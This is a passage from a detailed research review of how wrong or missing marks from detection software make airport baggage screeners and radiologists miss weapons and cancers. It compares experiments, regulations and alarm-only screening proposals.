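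Putting frames on bags with weapons also made weapons rarer among the unframed bags. The false-alarm group saw 64 guns and knives in its 454 unframed images, and the miscue group saw 32. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so part of the loss may have come from missed knives in unframed bags. Separate hit rates for knives with and without a miscue would show whether it did, but Huegli and colleagues published only the combined rate.

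They note that earlier studies found larger effects, including one in which students missed most targets after a miscue. They suggest that the knives were easier to spot in their colour images than in the greyscale images those studies used. The averaging probably explains some of the difference too.

Some knives count as missed even though the bag would have gone to secondary search at a checkpoint. This happened when the screener took the wrong frame for a bomb and clicked on it.

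### How screeners treated the wrong frames

Screeners counted as complying only if they stopped the bag and clicked on the framed object, a stricter definition than in the earlier experiments. They followed correct frames far more often than wrong ones. All three groups followed correct frames equally often, but the miscue group followed wrong frames less often than the other two. Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners recognised many miscues as errors and adapted to them.

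The difference between correct and wrong frames is very large and hard to dispute. The lower compliance in the miscue group is weaker evidence, because a bag with a miscue also contained a gun or a knife to click on. A screener who spotted the gun at once and never considered the frame would count as having rejected the alarm, though that screener must still have looked beyond the frame.

Trust in the aid did not differ between the groups. It averaged about 3 on a seven-point scale, lower than the 4.27 that Chavaillaz and colleagues found in 2019 among screeners whose aid always raised an alarm when a threat was present. Huegli and colleagues think that the bombs the aid missed shaped the screeners' trust and that the misplaced frames hardly affected it. If so, the screeners had noticed that the aid misses bombs, which fits their high hit rate on unmarked bombs.

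Wrong frames did not lead to more needless searches either. The rate at which screeners stopped harmless bags did not differ significantly between the groups and never exceeded the aid's own false alarm rate of 7%. This surprised the researchers because only two of the groups saw frames on harmless bags.

### Stopping early or being distracted

A wrong frame could plausibly make a screener miss a knife in two ways. The screener may inspect the framed object, decide that it is harmless, and clear the bag without searching the rest. Or the frame may draw attention away from the knife, so that the screener keeps searching, but badly.

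Huegli and colleagues mention stopping early as a possible explanation. They cite experiments, including Moher (2020), *Distracting Objects Induce Early Quitting in Visual Search*, in which conspicuous but irrelevant objects led people to give up sooner when there was no target and to miss more targets when there was one. The effect persisted when targets were rare.

Response times are weak evidence on whether wrong frames made screeners stop searching early, which would shorten their responses, or distracted them, which would lengthen them. The three groups took equally long over bags with weapons and equally long over harmless bags. But the researchers took each screener's median time over all the guns or all the knives, combining bags with and without a miscue. The harmless bags don't help, because the miscue group never saw a frame on one, and the false-alarm group saw a frame on only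 8% of them, too few to shift a median noticeably. The two effects could also cancel out, since a screener who spent one second on the frame and then stopped one second early would take as long as usual.

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, ran a cleaner test, though with 163 members of the public, most of them recruited online. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls on a cloudy background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the images contained a T. One group had no aid. The other two groups saw a red circle in every image with a T. It enclosed the T in 75% of these images for one group and in only 25% for the other, and otherwise enclosed an L. For both aided groups, half of the images without a T also had a circle around an L.

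| | No circle | Circle right 75% of the time | Circle right 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Ts found | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Ts found when the circle enclosed them | | 89% | 84% |
| Ts found when the circle enclosed an L | | 42% | 62% |
| Time to answer correctly that there was no T, with a circle on the image | 4.4 s (no circle) | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |

This experiment had an unaided group, so it could measure excess misses. The miss rate was 21 points higher than that group's after a miscue from the better aid, and practically no higher after one from the worse aid. People with the better aid also gave up sooner when the image contained no T, which is direct evidence that they stopped searching early. They gave up sooner on images without a circle as well, so part of the change was a general habit of shorter searches.

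When the image contained a T but the circle was in the wrong place, the time people took to find the T did not differ reliably from the unaided group's. So people can stop early often enough to miss many more targets without changing their average time on images with a target. The unchanged times for guns and knives in the screeners' experiment are therefore not evidence against early stopping.

Distraction alone doesn't explain the missed knives very well. Screeners took only about 3.3 seconds over a bag with a bomb, and if knives took a few seconds longer to find, there was still time to return to the rest of the image. A frame that only delayed the search would have made screeners slower, but to miss the knife they also had to decide that they had seen enough.

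Gaze data would be the best evidence. According to Moher and colleagues, a 2012 eye-tracking experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe found that people looked at less of the display when it contained marks of this kind, and missed more targets when a mark was on something other than the target. Huegli and colleagues recommend eye tracking with screeners to test whether miscues cut the search short or impair detection.

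In the experiment with letters, stopping early after a wrong circle was partly sensible. With the better aid, a circle around an L lowered the chance of a T elsewhere from 33% to 20%, because most such circles were on images without a T. With the worse aid, it raised the chance to 43%, and people kept searching. For screeners in the miscue group, a wrong frame meant that the bag certainly held a gun or a knife, so they should have searched harder, but they found fewer knives. They had little chance to learn what a wrong frame meant, because they saw few examples in practice and got no feedback during the test. But an explosives alarm gives no reason to expect fewer knives, so their misses are harder to explain as a rational response to the aid.

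### Instructions and secondary search

Huegli and colleagues repeat their earlier advice to send every marked bag to secondary search and to keep inspecting the images. In *Science & Security* (2025), CASRA's newsletter for practitioners, Hügli and Schwaninger give different advice based on the same experiment. They want screeners to inspect the whole image whenever the system raises an alarm, and they recommend computed tomography systems because they raise fewer false alarms.

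Sending every marked bag to secondary search solves the problem only if the officer looks for more than explosives. Opening the bag may well reveal the knife, but an officer who only tests it for traces of explosive will find nothing and clear the bag.

An instruction to inspect the whole image might help, but the screeners in this experiment already knew that a frame could appear in a bag with a gun or knife outside it, and they still missed more knives. Laboratory studies suggest that instructions reduce such effects without removing them. Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *Emphasizing responder speed or accuracy*, found this when they asked people to put accuracy first in a search with a conspicuous distractor. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told some participants to ignore the computer's marks. According to Moher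 and colleagues, these participants made fewer errors when the marks were wrong, but the marks still influenced them.

Another option is to show the mark later. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared marks shown with the image and marks shown only after people had searched it. Misses fell overall when the marks came second, and false alarms did not rise. No one appears to have tried this with screeners. It would probably slow the queue, since each bag would need a search and then a check of the marks, but it would keep a wrong frame from stopping screeners before they had searched the bag.

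### Rare threats and rare miscues

Threats were far more common in this experiment than at a checkpoint. Huegli and colleagues expect rarer threats to lower detection and make miscues more harmful. Detection would probably fall for the unmarked bombs too, so the limits of 28 to 40% may be too low for daily work.

The effect on miscues is less certain. In the experiment, 60% of the frames were on a bomb, but the figure would be about 10% if only 1% of bags contained one. In the experiment with letters, a circle that was on a T 38% of the time did harm, while one that was on a T 13% of the time did not. Those numbers don't transfer directly to baggage, but they give some reason to think an aid that is usually wrong disrupts the search less.

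Miscues would also be much less common than in the experiment, where half of the miscue group's knives had one. If an aid with a 7% false alarm rate frames harmless objects as often in bags with knives as in other bags, seven of every 100 knives would come with a miscue. With a loss of 16 to 32 points on those seven, screeners would miss one or two more of every 100 knives. If rarity doubled the harm, they would miss two to four more. With an older system that raises false alarms on 20% of bags, they would miss three to six more without that doubling.

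## Systems that also detect guns and knives

In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners had to find every gun and knife themselves because their aid detected only explosives. Newer software, which regulators call automated prohibited item detection, detects weapons and runs alongside an explosives system on the same scanner. Together they cover most of what a screener searches for, so a bag without an alarm is much more likely to be harmless, and the screener has more reason to relax.

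### Shape instead of material

Explosives detection systems recognise material, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires them to detect explosives regardless of shape, position or orientation. Software that detects guns, knives and other prohibited items works mostly from shape. Its developers train it on X-ray images in which people have labelled these items, and it then marks objects that look similar.

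*Human-machine interaction in future AvSec screening*, an undated blog post by the consultancy Point FWD, argues that many countries don't let screeners resolve explosives alarms on the screen because people can judge a gun the software has marked by eye but can't tell by looking whether a lump is explosive. Similarly, the European rules let screeners resolve a weapon alarm to their own satisfaction but require the bag to be screened again by another method after an explosives alarm. Explosives systems installed before July 2023 and used without the new software are an exception. Screeners can therefore still dismiss a correct alarm for a knife.

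Whether a screener would have found an unmarked weapon without the aid depends partly on which weapons the software misses. Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues, in *Seeing Through the Data*, ran six detectors on three public collections of X-ray images. The objects the detectors missed were typically smaller than the objects in the test images as a whole. On one collection, the best detector scored 0.91 out of 1 for images with a single prohibited item and 0.77 for images in which someone had deliberately hidden the item. (The score, mean average precision, rewards finding objects and penalises wrong marks.)

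Small and well-hidden objects are probably hard for people to spot too, although the study didn't test people. If so, screeners would miss many of the unmarked weapons even without an aid. The detectors were older research systems, so their scores don't show how well the products that airports now buy perform.

### What a missing frame tells the screener

In the 2022 experiment with electronic devices, about one unframed image in nine contained a threat, usually a gun or knife that the aid was not built to mark. If the aid had also marked three-quarters of the 32 guns and knives, 24 more threats would have been framed, and 12 of the remaining 314 unframed images, or one in 26, would have contained a threat.

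The screeners in that experiment found as many guns and knives as colleagues without an aid, but a missing frame gave them no information about weapons. With item detection software, a missing frame does give information about weapons, so their result can't be applied to those systems. The closest evidence comes from Rieger's novices, who searched a slightly smaller part of harmless bags with an aid that covered every kind of threat.

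### European tests and national approvals

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an association of European states, has a shared programme of laboratory tests for security equipment. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* lists authorities in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as contributors. The United States Transportation Security Administration joined as an associate in June 2025. Since 2020 the European Commission has required these tests before equipment can be approved in the European Union. Isaac-Medina and colleagues describe the programme's method for testing item detection software as possibly the first internationally recognised performance standard for any object detection algorithm.

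The 2023 regulation provides for three standards for the software and leaves their requirements to a separate Commission decision. Only two products appear on the list that ECAC (2026) updated on 28 July, and both meet Standard 1:

- software by the Israeli company SeeTrue on scanners by Analogic and Rapiscan, from 7 January 2026
- software by Smiths Detection on its own HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX scanner, from 10 April 2026

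The list specifies each tested configuration, down to the part numbers of the trays, but gives no hit rates or false alarm rates, so an outsider can't work out how many guns or knives a listed system leaves unmarked.

ECAC states that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, and that each country's aviation security authority remains responsible for both. Some manufacturers still call a place on this list a certification. SeeTrue (2026) announced that it had received "formal ECAC certification and approval", and Smiths Detection used similar language in April.

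Some countries acted before the European results came out. The Netherlands approved a Smiths Detection algorithm in October 2024 (Bielby, 2024, *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection's automated detection algorithm*), and SeeTrue says it received Dutch certification in April 2025. In Germany, the interior ministry worked with the Federal Police to set certification requirements. Passenger Terminal Today reported in January 2026 that Frankfurt Airport was using item detection software in all its terminals, on more than 50 Smiths Detection computed tomography scanners. That was about eleven weeks before ECAC added software for Smiths Detection scanners to its list. Security staff at Frankfurt decide what to do about the items the software detects. The airport did not say in its announcement whether they also look at every image that triggers no alarm.

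### No count of the weapons that screeners miss

Frankfurt's screeners work with this software every day, yet no published experiment appears to have measured how many unmarked guns or knives professional screeners miss when they use it. CASRA's publication list, which runs to 2025, includes nothing on this. Its recent work on computed tomography concerns images and training, such as a 2025 experiment which found that screeners detect bombs in checked baggage better in three-dimensional images than in two-dimensional ones of the same quality. CASRA's 2025 eye-tracking experiment with item detection software could help, but its results have not been published.

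*Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening* (Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi, 2025) reports the one published experiment on professionals and this software. The experiment randomly assigned 33 screeners to receive either basic or detailed information about the software, then had them explain X-ray images on which the software had made correct or incorrect suggestions. Those with detailed information did better on a knowledge test, but they explained the images no better and trusted the software no more.

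With about 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a briefing alone teaches screeners when to be suspicious if the software draws no frame. Staufer and colleagues suggest going through examples of the software's decisions or letting screeners gain experience with it in training.

### Eighteen students and an aid for weapons

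The only recent experiment on how people perform with an aid that detects weapons was small, and its participants were not screeners. Xin Zhou's *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, the subway study, analysed data from 18 graduate students, six at each level of the aid's reliability. Zhou recruited 21 but explained only one of the three exclusions, that of a student who was less accurate than the aid. Excluding people for that reason tends to make the students look better relative to the aid alone.

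The students looked for guns, knives, scissors and cutters in colour images, 30% of which contained one. They had 9 seconds per image and knew how reliable their aid was. Each student judged 100 images with each type of alarm. The simple alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe", with a red frame around any item the aid detected. The graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when the aid was less certain.

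Students using the simple alarm had higher sensitivity than the aid alone, by about 70%, 41% and 11% at the three levels. These gains look less impressive beside Zhou's estimate that the students' unaided d′ would have been roughly 2, though the experiment had no unaided condition to test that estimate. The last two columns of the table are calculated. The final column gives the theoretical upper limit for a person and an aid that make independent errors, using the same method as for Liechty's knife experiments.

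| Aid's reliability | d′ of the aid alone | Gain over the aid | d′ of students with simple alarms | Best possible, if unaided d′ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 70% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 41% | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 11% | 2.8 | 3.2 |

If the estimate of 2 is right, the students with the weakest aid far outperformed it but did slightly worse than they would have without it. The 70% gain therefore shows that people can add a lot to a poor aid, but not that such an aid helps them.

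At 90% reliability, students using graded alarms had an average sensitivity of 1.87, below the 2.56 of the aid alone, although the graded alarms should have helped them avoid omission errors. The simple "Safe" message covered 66 of every 100 images, three of which contained a threat. The graded version split these into 57 "Safe" images with one threat and nine "Possible safe" images with two, so a student who rechecked only those nine could have found two-thirds of the threats the aid had missed. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion when simply following the aid would have worked well.

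The difference between simple and graded alarms at this level was statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the comparison included only six people. Each saw only 30 threats per type of alarm, and for someone who had found 28, missing one more would lower d′ by about 0.2. The paper also doesn't report results separately for threats that the aid called safe, so it gives no omission rate.

### Showing people only the images with an alarm

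In a third condition, the students never saw the images that the aid had classed as safe. Airports may adopt the same arrangement, which the industry calls "alarm-only" screening or "image on alarm". The screener looks only at bags that raise an alarm, and the rest go straight back to passengers. This goes further than automated decision for explosives alarms, where a person still looks at the unmarked bags.

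European law already allows this. Since April 2023, where an airport uses an explosives system, each image must be "viewed by the screener or analysed by" item detection software. On ordinary X-ray machines, a person must still view every image. A February 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449*, did not change the chapter on cabin baggage. Bielby (2026) reports in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* that the system is approved for alarm-only work, though "certification" is the manufacturer's word for what ECAC regards as a test result.

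Under this arrangement, screeners can't make omission errors, because nobody judges a bag that raises no alarm. Every threat the machine misses gets through. The cause of a miss is also no longer in doubt. If a screener working alone would have found 60 of 100 threats the machine missed, hiding the images causes 60 of the 100 misses.

The earlier experiments with bombs give an idea of how much screeners would have lost if they had seen only the marked images.

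| Experiment | Bombs stopped by screeners using the aid | Unmarked bombs they stopped, as a share of all bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete bombs, 2025 | 90 to 93% | 15 to 23% |
| Bombs in devices in trays, 2022 | about 54% | 10% |
| Bombs in devices in bags, 2022 | about 39% | about 5% |

The aid marked three-quarters of the bombs in each case. In the 2025 study, screeners who saw only marked images could have stopped at most 75% of the bombs, instead of 90% or more. With devices left in bags, they would have lost little, because they rarely recognised the unmarked bombs. Hiding unmarked images therefore loses the most detections when people are good at finding the threat. Better software would reduce this loss by leaving fewer threats unmarked.

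For guns and knives, the arrangement could still beat screeners working alone. The certified screeners who worked without an aid in 2019 stopped about 76% of them. If the software marked 90% and screeners confirmed 95% of the weapons it marked, they would stop about 86%. At a prevalence of 1% and a false alarm rate of 10%, they would view only 1,080 of every 10,000 images, and one in 12 of those would contain a threat, instead of one in 100. Screeners might therefore make better use of the alarms. In its blog post, Point FWD also expects smaller staffing needs and a steadier flow of bags.

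But this comparison assumes that the software misses weapons at random. An attacker who knew which knives it fails to mark could pack one, and no screener would see the image. Airports would also learn less about the software's errors. At present, a screener who finds an unmarked knife reveals a miss. If screeners no longer saw images without marks, airports would depend on covert tests or laboratory trials to discover misses. They could keep some of that check by showing screeners a random share of these images, including some with projected threats.

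The views of Zhou's students are a poor reason to hide images. At 70% reliability, where the hidden images would include nine of every 30 threats, the students considered hiding them unacceptable. At 90%, they rated it above both other types of alarm on all five measures of trust, although only the difference in perceived reliability was statistically significant. Zhou concludes that a simple alarm or even hidden images suit a highly reliable system. However, Zhou left the hidden-image condition out of the d′ analysis as not comparable with the other two, so the paper has no detection scores to support hiding images.

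## Radiologists reading images in which the software left a lesion unmarked

No published experiment has counted the unmarked guns and knives that professional screeners miss, but several have counted the unmarked lesions that trained readers miss on mammograms and chest X-rays. The better experiments also had readers judge the same images without software, so researchers can calculate how many more lesions they miss with it. Estimates of this increase range from about five percentage points to more than 30, and much of the variation comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

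In breast screening, a reader examines two X-ray views of each breast and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Readers working without software miss many cancers. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, reports that Dutch screening found 6,303 cancers in 2024, in 0.72% of the women screened. Each year, doctors diagnose about 2,200 more within two years of a clear screening result. Estimates of the share of these cancers that are visible in hindsight on the earlier images range from 17 to 58%.

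### Twenty cancers that the software missed

An early British trial tested R2 ImageChecker, a program that printed marks on a paper copy of the mammogram. Fifty readers judged 180 cases with and without the program, and on average it made no significant difference to their decisions. But the program missed only about 16 of the trial's cancers, too few to show what readers do when it misses one.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, therefore put together 60 new cases. (CAD is computer-aided detection.) Thirty had cancer, and the researchers deliberately included 20 that the software had missed. In nine of those 20 it had placed no marks, and in the other 11 it had marked only harmless areas. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the 60 cases with the software's output. Twelve were radiologists, and most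 of the others were radiographers trained to read mammograms.

The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. This was so low that Alberdi and colleagues added an unaided condition they had not planned, with 19 other readers.

| Cases | Number | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only on harmless areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
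| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The excess was 25 points for cancers with no mark and 13 points for those with marks in the wrong place. Six experienced readers later re-examined the cancers, and Alberdi and colleagues judged from their findings that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those six, the excess falls slightly, to 21 and 12 points.

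The rest of the table gives reason to treat these figures with caution. Readers with the software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer of the healthy women. A correct mark can hardly make a cancer harder to see, so this group may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they added the second group after seeing the first group's results. The software group had 12 radiologists and the other had six.

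On the normal-curve scale behind d′ and c, the two groups' hit rates on correctly marked cancers differ by 0.4. If the software group was more reluctant to recall by that amount on every case, it would have recalled about 31% of the cancers without marks and 50% of those with misplaced marks. It actually recalled 21% and 53%. General reluctance could therefore explain all of the group's extra misses on cancers with misplaced marks and about 15 of the 25 percentage points on unmarked cancers. This estimate is rough because the difference on correctly marked cancers was not statistically significant. The software could also have caused the reluctance.

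The software left only nine cancers unmarked, and the 20 readers who used it recalled some of these far more often than others. Sixteen readers recalled the same one, which accounts for almost half of the group's correct decisions on the nine.

These readers also had reason to trust the software more than they should have in this test. In the earlier trial's sets of 60 cases, between one in 12 and one in four of the cases without marks had cancer. In the new set, one in three did, and Alberdi and colleagues did not warn the readers of the change. Only ten readers returned the questionnaire afterwards, and four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

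### The same readers with and without the software

Comparing each reader's decisions with and without the software removes the differences between groups. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, made this comparison using the paper forms from the original trial, on which the 50 readers had drawn each feature they noticed and rated how suspicious it looked. The researchers set aside 14 cancers that every reader had recalled under both conditions. The software had correctly marked 48 of the 82 visible features in the other 45 cancers.

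With the software, readers were 4.7 points less likely to note a cancer feature it had not marked correctly and 1.6 points more likely to note one it had marked correctly, both statistically significant changes. Averaged over all 82 features, the changes nearly cancelled out, which is why the trial had seemed to show that the software had no effect.

An excess of about five points is much smaller than the 25 points of 2004, probably in part because the control was better. Another reason is that a cancer often appears in both views of the breast, so the software may have missed it in one view but alerted the reader by marking it in the other. For the same reason, overlooking a feature is less serious than failing to recall a patient. Readers recalled the woman in 1,450 of 2,142 readings with the software and in 1,438 without it, so patients as a group were no worse off.

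In about 13.5% of those recalls, the woman had cancer, but the reader recalled her because of a harmless area and did not identify the cancer. This happened in 196 readings with the software and 196 without it. Studies that count only recalls, including the 2004 experiment, treat these readings as correct.

In about 28% of cases in the trial, a reader's recall decision with the software differed from the same reader's decision without it. Readers are inconsistent, and many of those changes would probably have happened if the reader had simply judged the case twice. Counting the cancers that a reader found alone but missed with the software therefore overstates the harm, unless researchers subtract the cancers that the reader found only with the software.

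### Three experiments with newer AI

Three recent experiments had the same readers judge the same images with and without AI. They differ in how they produced the AI's misses.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, used a fictitious AI. One of the researchers decided what it would report on 90 chest X-rays, half of them with lung cancer, and made it call four of the cancers normal and eight healthy patients abnormal. The word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared on the image, and the experimenter read it aloud. Radiologists judged all 90 images in one session without AI and three sessions with it. Six radiologists took part, but the analysis excludes one who had guessed that the researchers were studying the radiologists' behaviour.

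*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an AuntMinnie news report on a paper published in *Radiology* in July 2026, describes a University of Nottingham experiment with 60 mammograms. Ten readers judged the mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product that had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the readers worked in the British national screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience.

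Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which contained a single nodule or mass. Boxes on the images imitated an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the radiologists knew both figures. The boxes missed 24 randomly chosen lesions. Twelve of these were in images with no box, and the other 12 were in images with a box on something harmless, such as a rib overlap.

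| | Bernstein and colleagues | Nottingham team | Matsumoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Lesions the AI missed | 4 | 14 | 24 |
| Source of the misses | chosen by a researcher | commercial product | random draw |
| First session | without AI | without AI | with AI |
| Missed without AI | 3% | 29% | 43% |
| Missed with AI | 21 to 33% | 61% | 56% |
| Excess misses (calculated) | 18 to 30 points | 32 points | 12.5 points |

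The Nottingham percentages come from median sensitivities. The percentages for Matsumoto and colleagues combine lesions that had no box with lesions whose box was misplaced. Their paper reports accuracy separately only for lesions with no box, but the rest can be calculated from each radiologist's overall sensitivity.

#### Easy cancers and the word "Normal"

In Bernstein's study, five radiologists each read the four cancers that the AI called normal, giving 20 answers per session. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model and correspond to about one miss without AI and four to seven with it. These counts are too small to determine the size of the effect precisely.

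The results are good evidence that the AI caused the radiologists to miss more lesions. When the AI wrongly called healthy patients abnormal, the radiologists' false alarm rate on those images rose from 51% to between 80 and 86%. They therefore moved towards the AI's answer both when it missed lesions and when it raised false alarms, and their accuracy improved on the images it got right. Growing reluctance to call images abnormal, fatigue or practice over the sessions would not produce that pattern.

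Radiologists nearly always found the four cancers that the AI missed when they read by themselves, so a wrong AI result could lower their detection rate a lot. Real software probably misses harder cancers, some of which readers would miss anyway. Hearing somebody read out "Normal" is also a stronger message than seeing no mark. In this experiment "Normal" was good evidence that an image had no cancer, since only four of the 41 images that the AI called normal contained one, compared with half of all the images.

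The radiologists seemed to miss fewer cancers in two variations. The miss rate was 33% when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file and 27% when they believed it would not, but this difference was not significant. The rate fell to 21% when the AI also drew a box around each area it flagged as suspicious. The four cancers that the AI missed had no box, so any benefit must have been indirect. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which they could spend on the images without one. However, the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every image three times.

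#### Fewer recalls of every kind

In the Nottingham experiment, the median reader found about ten of the 14 cancers without the software and between five and six with it. This is the largest increase in misses in any of these experiments, and the study used a real product and experienced readers.

The readers also recalled fewer healthy women when they used the software. On normal images with a false mark, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, even though the mark should have pushed readers towards recall. The software put three marks on one normal mammogram, which six of the ten readers recalled without the software but only two recalled with it.

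Readers may simply have been more reluctant to report cancer in the second reading than in the first. If their reluctance grew by the amount that those normal images imply, that alone would have cut sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the software missed from 71% to about 51%, and the missing marks would account for about 12 of the 32 points lost. But the product also displayed a suspicion score with each mark, and the three scores on that mammogram were only 10 to 35%. Low scores may have reassured readers, in which case the AI also caused the extra reluctance. Sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the product did mark would help to decide between these explanations, but AuntMinnie does not give it.

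#### One radiologist who followed the boxes

The average excess of 12.5 points in Matsumoto's experiment describes none of the three radiologists.

| Lesions found | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 correctly marked, with boxes | 80 | 95 | 82 |
| The same 96, without boxes | 67 | 79 | 61 |
| 24 that the boxes missed, with boxes | 17 | 2 | 13 |
| The same 24, without boxes | 14 | 16 | 11 |

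Two radiologists found slightly more of the unmarked lesions with boxes than without them. The third found only two, compared with 16 without boxes. This radiologist followed the boxes almost everywhere and did better overall as a result. Sensitivity rose only from 79% to 81%, because the radiologist found 16 more marked lesions but 14 fewer unmarked ones, while specificity rose from 63% to 82%. A hospital that looked only at these totals would see that the software had helped this radiologist on these images, but not that patients with unmarked lesions would have been much better off if the radiologist had worked alone.

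The session with boxes came first, the reverse of the order in the other two experiments. Any general change between readings would affect the comparison in the opposite direction, but it could not explain why one person changed much more than the others.

Despite the random draw, the unmarked lesions were harder to find than the marked ones. Without boxes, the radiologists found 72% of the marked lesions and only 57% of the unmarked ones. This difference accounts for 15 of the 45 percentage points between the two groups in the session with boxes.

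### Where the readers looked

Alberdi and colleagues considered the same two explanations that could apply to screeners. Readers may search less carefully, or they may dismiss a doubtful feature because the software did not mark it. The software's makers intended it only to draw attention to features, so a reader who dismisses a feature because it is unmarked is using the software as a diagnostic aid.

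The 2008 analysis offers slight evidence that readers overlooked features the software left unmarked. Readers' marks with a low suspicion rating became about one point less common, but they should have become more common if readers had noticed these features and merely become less worried about them. However, a reader who dismissed a feature completely may not have drawn it on the form at all.

The Nottingham team tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. The differences are statistically significant but only about 6% and 4%, which seems too small to account for a fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39%. Neither figure shows whether a reader looked at the cancer. With the AI, readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases without any marks and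 34 seconds over cases with four or more. To tell whether the lack of a mark had shortened the search, one would need reading times for the same unmarked cases without the AI.

In two other eye-tracking experiments, AI had opposite effects on how much of the image readers looked at. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues compared mammogram readings with and without AI. The 12 radiologists judged 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*. With AI, they detected cancer more accurately and looked longer at the lesions, but they looked at less of the rest of the breast, where an unmarked cancer could be.

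When the boxes were on, Matsumoto's radiologists covered about 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer per image. That analysis is weak evidence about unmarked lesions, because it included only correctly marked ones and the radiologists were seeing the images for the first time when the boxes were on. The radiologist who followed the boxes was the fastest of the three in both sessions, with a median of about five seconds per image, and covered only about half of the lung area, compared with 62 to 86% for the other two. Perhaps people who search little to begin with rely on the boxes most, but three people are too few to show it.

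### Studies that give no excess

Other studies of AI errors in radiology are sometimes cited for the same point, but they measure something else.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image is, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading, so they don't show how many errors the suggestions added. The experiment also tested wrong ratings rather than unmarked lesions.

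*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers interpreted brain scans with and without AI, but its main result concerns scans that the AI falsely marked. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

Experience may protect readers against false marks more than against missing marks. The Nottingham readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed far more of the cancers that the AI had missed.

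Two further studies suggest little harm but don't settle the question. In *Deep Learning for Early Breast Cancer Detection on Contrast-Enhanced Breast MRI*, three radiologists looked for 76 small breast cancers and found 89.5% without AI and 86.8% with it. That is six fewer detections over 228 readings, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper does not separate the cancers that the AI marked from those it missed, so losses in one group could have been offset by gains in the other, as they were in the British trial.

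*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examines the effect of replacing the first of two mammogram readers with an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would reach the correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI than if it came from a person. The second readers were evidently willing to overrule the AI, but they may mostly have been dismissing false alarms, because the AI raised more of these than the human first readers did and the comparison combines them with misses. The comparison is also only between AI and human first readers, so it doesn't show how the second readers would have done alone.

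### Who took part in the 2017 mammogram experiments

*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) tested volunteers whom the researchers had trained to look for masses in mammogram images, but papers on baggage screening cite it as a study of radiologists. The 24 people in the first experiment were 25 years old on average. The mistake is easy to make because of the title, and because participants missed a large proportion of the cancers when the software's marks were wrong.

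Kunar and colleagues say they worked in the laboratory because radiologists have little time for experiments, some studies of software in breast screening had only two or three readers, and cancers are so rare in daily work that data accumulate slowly. For a study published in 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe needed six months to slip 50 mammograms with cancer into the normal workload of a screening service. The readers missed more of these cancers than they did when cancers were common, which suggests that unaided miss rates measured on test sets full of cancers are lower than those in daily work. Other studies of medical readers, including one by Gur and colleagues in 2003, found that rarity made little difference.

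Kunar and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues on how wrong marks affect actual radiologists. In that study, marks seemed to reduce the detection of cancers in unmarked areas. The study included only a few radiologists, and cancers were common in its images.

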